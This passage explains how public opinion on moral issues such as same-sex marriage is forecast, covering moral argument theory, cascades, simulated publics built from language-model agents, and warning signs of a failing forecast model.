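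Gallup notes that the fall came while conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programs, and Charlesworth and colleagues also suspect political rhetoric. Neither source tests this explanation against others. A model can record the fall without explaining it, but then it can't predict how long the fall will last.

In its 2024 report, *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.*, Gallup expected support to start growing again at some point in the coming decades if younger adults and new generations kept their higher levels of support. This forecast is based on cohort replacement, and its condition may not hold. Charlesworth and colleagues found that anti-gay bias rose faster among younger people than among older ones after 2021, though younger people were still less biased in 2024. The forecast is also hard to test because it sets no deadline. A testable version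 would give a level of support, a year and a range.

### Forecasting from moral arguments

A straight trend line extends past change without explaining it. Pontus Strimling, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and colleagues propose an explanation called moral argument theory. It assumes that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty can sway everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity sway only moral conservatives. Supporters of same-sex marriage appeal mainly to fairness and liberty, and opponents to purity and authority, so the supporters have an "argument advantage". The theory predicts that the side with this advantage will gain ground, and that a larger advantage will mean faster gains.

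In 2019, the researchers reported that these predictions closely matched 44 years of American polling. They studied 74 issues, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, which gives euthanasia as an example of an issue where change is slower because both sides have powerful arguments.

To measure the advantage, the researchers show people a list of general arguments, such as that someone acts unfairly. People tick those that support their own position and those that they expect opponents to use. For each generally accepted argument, the researchers subtract the share of people who tick it for one side from the share who tick it for the other. The average of these differences is the argument advantage, which runs from −1 to 1. The forecast is then

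log-odds of support at time T + τ = log-odds at time T + (α + β × argument advantage) × τ

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the share in favor to the share against, and using them keeps every forecast between 0% and 100%. The analyst estimates α and β from past changes on many issues, and so can make a forecast even for an issue with no survey history.

*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) compared this formula's forecasts with forecasts that extended the past trend and forecasts that assumed no change. It forecast 63 opinions in 2018 using data up to several cutoff dates, and then 60 opinions in a survey that had not yet appeared. The table converts the results into typical errors in percentage points.

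| Forecast period | Argument advantage | Past trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2018 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 2014 to 2018 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 2016 to 2018 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 2018 to 2021 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

The formula does best over eight years, but that row is not a pure forecast because the researchers collected the ratings of arguments well after 2010. People may more easily think of good arguments for a view once it is popular. Young and old people gave nearly the same ratings, as did supporters and opponents, which makes it less likely that a view's popularity affected the ratings. Nobody has directly tested whether the ratings stay the same over decades.

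The last row is the stricter test, because the researchers published their plan before they saw the data. The formula was more accurate than a forecast of no change, by a small but statistically significant amount, and tied with a forecast based on the past trend. It got the direction of change right for 68% of the opinions, compared with 60% for the trend forecast. The survey also changed its interview method, which cut the response rate from 60% to 17% and probably added to the errors in all the forecasts.

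Strimling and colleagues then removed 14 questions connected to the George Floyd protests and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The theory's typical error fell to 4.0 points, compared with 4.3 for continuing the trend and 4.6 for assuming no change. But they chose these questions after seeing the results, and a governing AI can't skip the issues that events disrupt. The theory could therefore describe the slow drift in a model's rule of change, but the model still needs a separate term for shocks.

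A later test covers much more of the world. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) compared argument advantages with opinion changes on 33 issues in 94 societies and found a correlation of 0.63. Several of the issues overlap, including two questions on homosexuality and three on abortion, so they aren't 33 independent tests. The model failed most clearly on equal rights for legal immigrants, where support fell even though the generally accepted arguments favored equal rights. The researchers suggest that rising immigration raised practical concerns that moral arguments don't capture.

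The persuasion step has some experimental support. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine issues, and the results broadly supported the assumption. Earlier experiments had mixed results.

The fall in Republican support is a harder problem. In the theory's equations, conservatives find both kinds of argument equally persuasive, so they move toward whatever opinion they hear most:

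change in conservative support = k × q × (l − c)

Here l and c are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favored opinion, q is the share of liberals in the population, and k is the rate at which arguments reach and persuade people. Under this equation, conservative support must rise whenever liberal support is higher. Party is only a rough guide to moral type, but with Democrats at 87% and Republicans at 55%, the equation predicts that Republican support would rise, and it fell by 18 points. Strimling and colleagues accept that events can temporarily push opinion away from the predicted path. A four-year decline fits that exception, but a decline that lasted decades would be strong evidence against the theory.

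### Why cascades look obvious afterward

Surveys can at least show a gradual change in values as it happens, but they may miss the discontent behind a revolution because people hide it through preference falsification. Kuran's 1991 article *Now out of Never* adds that East Europeans had misled even themselves about the chances of a successful uprising.

A revolution looks inevitable afterward because people who had hidden their discontent now describe it freely, and others have reason to exaggerate how long they had opposed the old government. An analyst who fits a model to such accounts will find signs of discontent that no one could have observed in time. Mukharji and Zeckhauser (2019) argue more generally that hindsight leads people to overestimate how predictable events such as the Soviet collapse were. A test of a cascade model should therefore use only records made before the event.

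It is easy to make the same mistake with slower changes. Rosenfeld links the sudden drop in disapproval of gay sex after 1991 to Bill Clinton's first presidential campaign, in which he promised to support gay rights, and to the growing number of gay people who came out to friends and relatives. Both explanations are plausible, but Rosenfeld already knew when opinion had shifted and looked for events near that date. An analyst in the 1980s might just as reasonably have expected the AIDS crisis to change opinion, and disapproval was slightly higher in 1988 than in 1980.

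A model can still estimate how vulnerable a norm is. Threshold models have predicted collapse well in laboratories, where researchers set the payoffs. Outside the laboratory, a model can give only a probability, and one outcome is little evidence of whether that probability was right. If a model gives each of 50 unrelated norms a 10% chance of collapsing within ten years, about five should collapse, but any number from one to nine would be consistent with the forecast. This test would take a decade and still leave a wide range of possible error.

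Early-warning signals would be useful, but there is little evidence that they work in social systems. Charlesworth and colleagues found that implicit bias on race, skin tone, disability and body weight began to rise about a year before the bias people reported did. On sexuality, the two measures changed direction within a month of each other, so the implicit test gave no useful warning. The researchers also identified these changes using data through 2024, whereas someone watching in mid-2020 would have seen only a few unusual months.

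Even a good signal is hard to use when the event it predicts is rare. Suppose 2% of norms collapse in a given period, and a signal appears before 80% of those collapses but also for 10% of the norms that survive. Among 1,000 norms, it would give 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so a government that acted on every warning would be wrong about six times out of seven.

### Simulated publics

Real cascades are too rare to provide many tests, so researchers have begun to simulate publics with language models. Each AI agent plays one person, and the agents interact over many rounds. In an experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), groups of such agents settled on shared conventions without central direction, and a committed minority could overturn them. The groups could also develop a collective bias that the agents did not show individually. An analyst therefore can't validate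 a simulated public just by checking each agent's answers against a survey.

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) describes this method as promising but still unreliable, citing assessments from 2024 and 2025 that found inconsistent and biased behavior in the agents. Newer models may do better.

Two problems would remain even with very capable models. First, recent training text reports that support for same-sex marriage rose, so a language model's success in "forecasting" that rise from 2004 would prove little. A fair test would use either a model trained only on text from before the forecast's start date or changes in opinion that happened after the model was trained. Second, agents that run on one model may resemble one another more than people do. Cascades depend on how thresholds are distributed, so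 simulating a public with too little variety could produce badly wrong results.

Simulated publics are more useful for checking the analyst's methods. The analyst creates a public with known private views and thresholds, generates surveys from it, and sees whether the forecasting model can recover those views and thresholds. Simple agents with explicit rules are often better for this, because she can see why a result occurs. Shymanski and colleagues use agents that adopt whatever behavior has been most common around them, plus committed agents who move about the network. In many versions, the committed minority always won if the simulation ran long enough, and it won sooner when agents moved faster. As in Xie and colleagues' simulation, that result depends on nobody being committed to the old convention, so a governing AI that learned from these simulations would expect every persistent minority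 to win.

### Signs of a failing model

Errors that all run in one direction suggest that a model lacks a mechanism. Charlesworth and colleagues used data from 2007 to 2020 to forecast twelve measures of bias. The forecasts showed bias falling or staying nearly flat, but all twelve measures rose. The method forecast a 44% decline in implicit anti-gay bias, which instead rose 9%. The same method had forecast 2016 to 2020 accurately, so passing one test did not guarantee passing the next. The same events may have moved all twelve measures, so this may be closer to one large error than to twelve separate ones.

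Another sign is a forecast range that is too narrow. About 80% of outcomes should fall inside the 80% ranges. Charlesworth and colleagues say that most of their measures fell outside, but their monthly figures are more favorable. For eight of the twelve measures, at least 80% of months were inside. Implicit bias about age did worst, with 33%. Counting months can easily make a model look better or worse than it is, because neighboring months share the same errors, so 48 months of one series amount to far fewer than 48 separate tests. Ranges can also be wide enough even when every forecast gets the direction of change wrong, so an analyst needs to check both width and direction.

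The errors in the 2014 to 2018 test offer a rough guide to how wide a four-year range should be. If errors follow a bell curve, the no-change forecast's typical error of 4.8 points gives a 95% range of about 9 points either way. For same-sex marriage, a no-change forecast from 2022 gives a 2026 range of 62% to 80%, which includes the 65% that Gallup found. The straight trend, with a typical error of 4.3 points, gives a range of 69% to 86%, which is entirely above Gallup's result.

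Testing a model only on changes that succeeded produces the failure that is hardest to notice. Suppose 100 campaigns try to overturn a norm and 10 succeed. A model that predicts success for every campaign will be right 10 times out of 10 if the analyst tests it only on the successes, but 10 times out of 100 if she tests it on all the campaigns. Same-sex marriage is the most tempting test case because opinion on it moved further than on any other issue in Rosenfeld's comparison. A model tuned to it would predict far too much change elsewhere. For example, support for allowing a poor woman to get an abortion if she can't afford more children was 49% in 1972 and 44% in 2016.

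The analyst should choose the test issues before looking at how they turned out, for example by taking every moral question that a survey asked in 1990. The set should include reversals such as marijuana, where support for legalization rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and then rose again. Comparing only the first and last surveys would miss the fall. Even a full list of survey questions would omit some issues. Rosenfeld, for example, could include only questions that the survey had asked at least three times over ten years or more. Pollsters may never have asked about a campaign that failed early, so the analyst would have to look for it in newspapers and the records of the groups that ran it.
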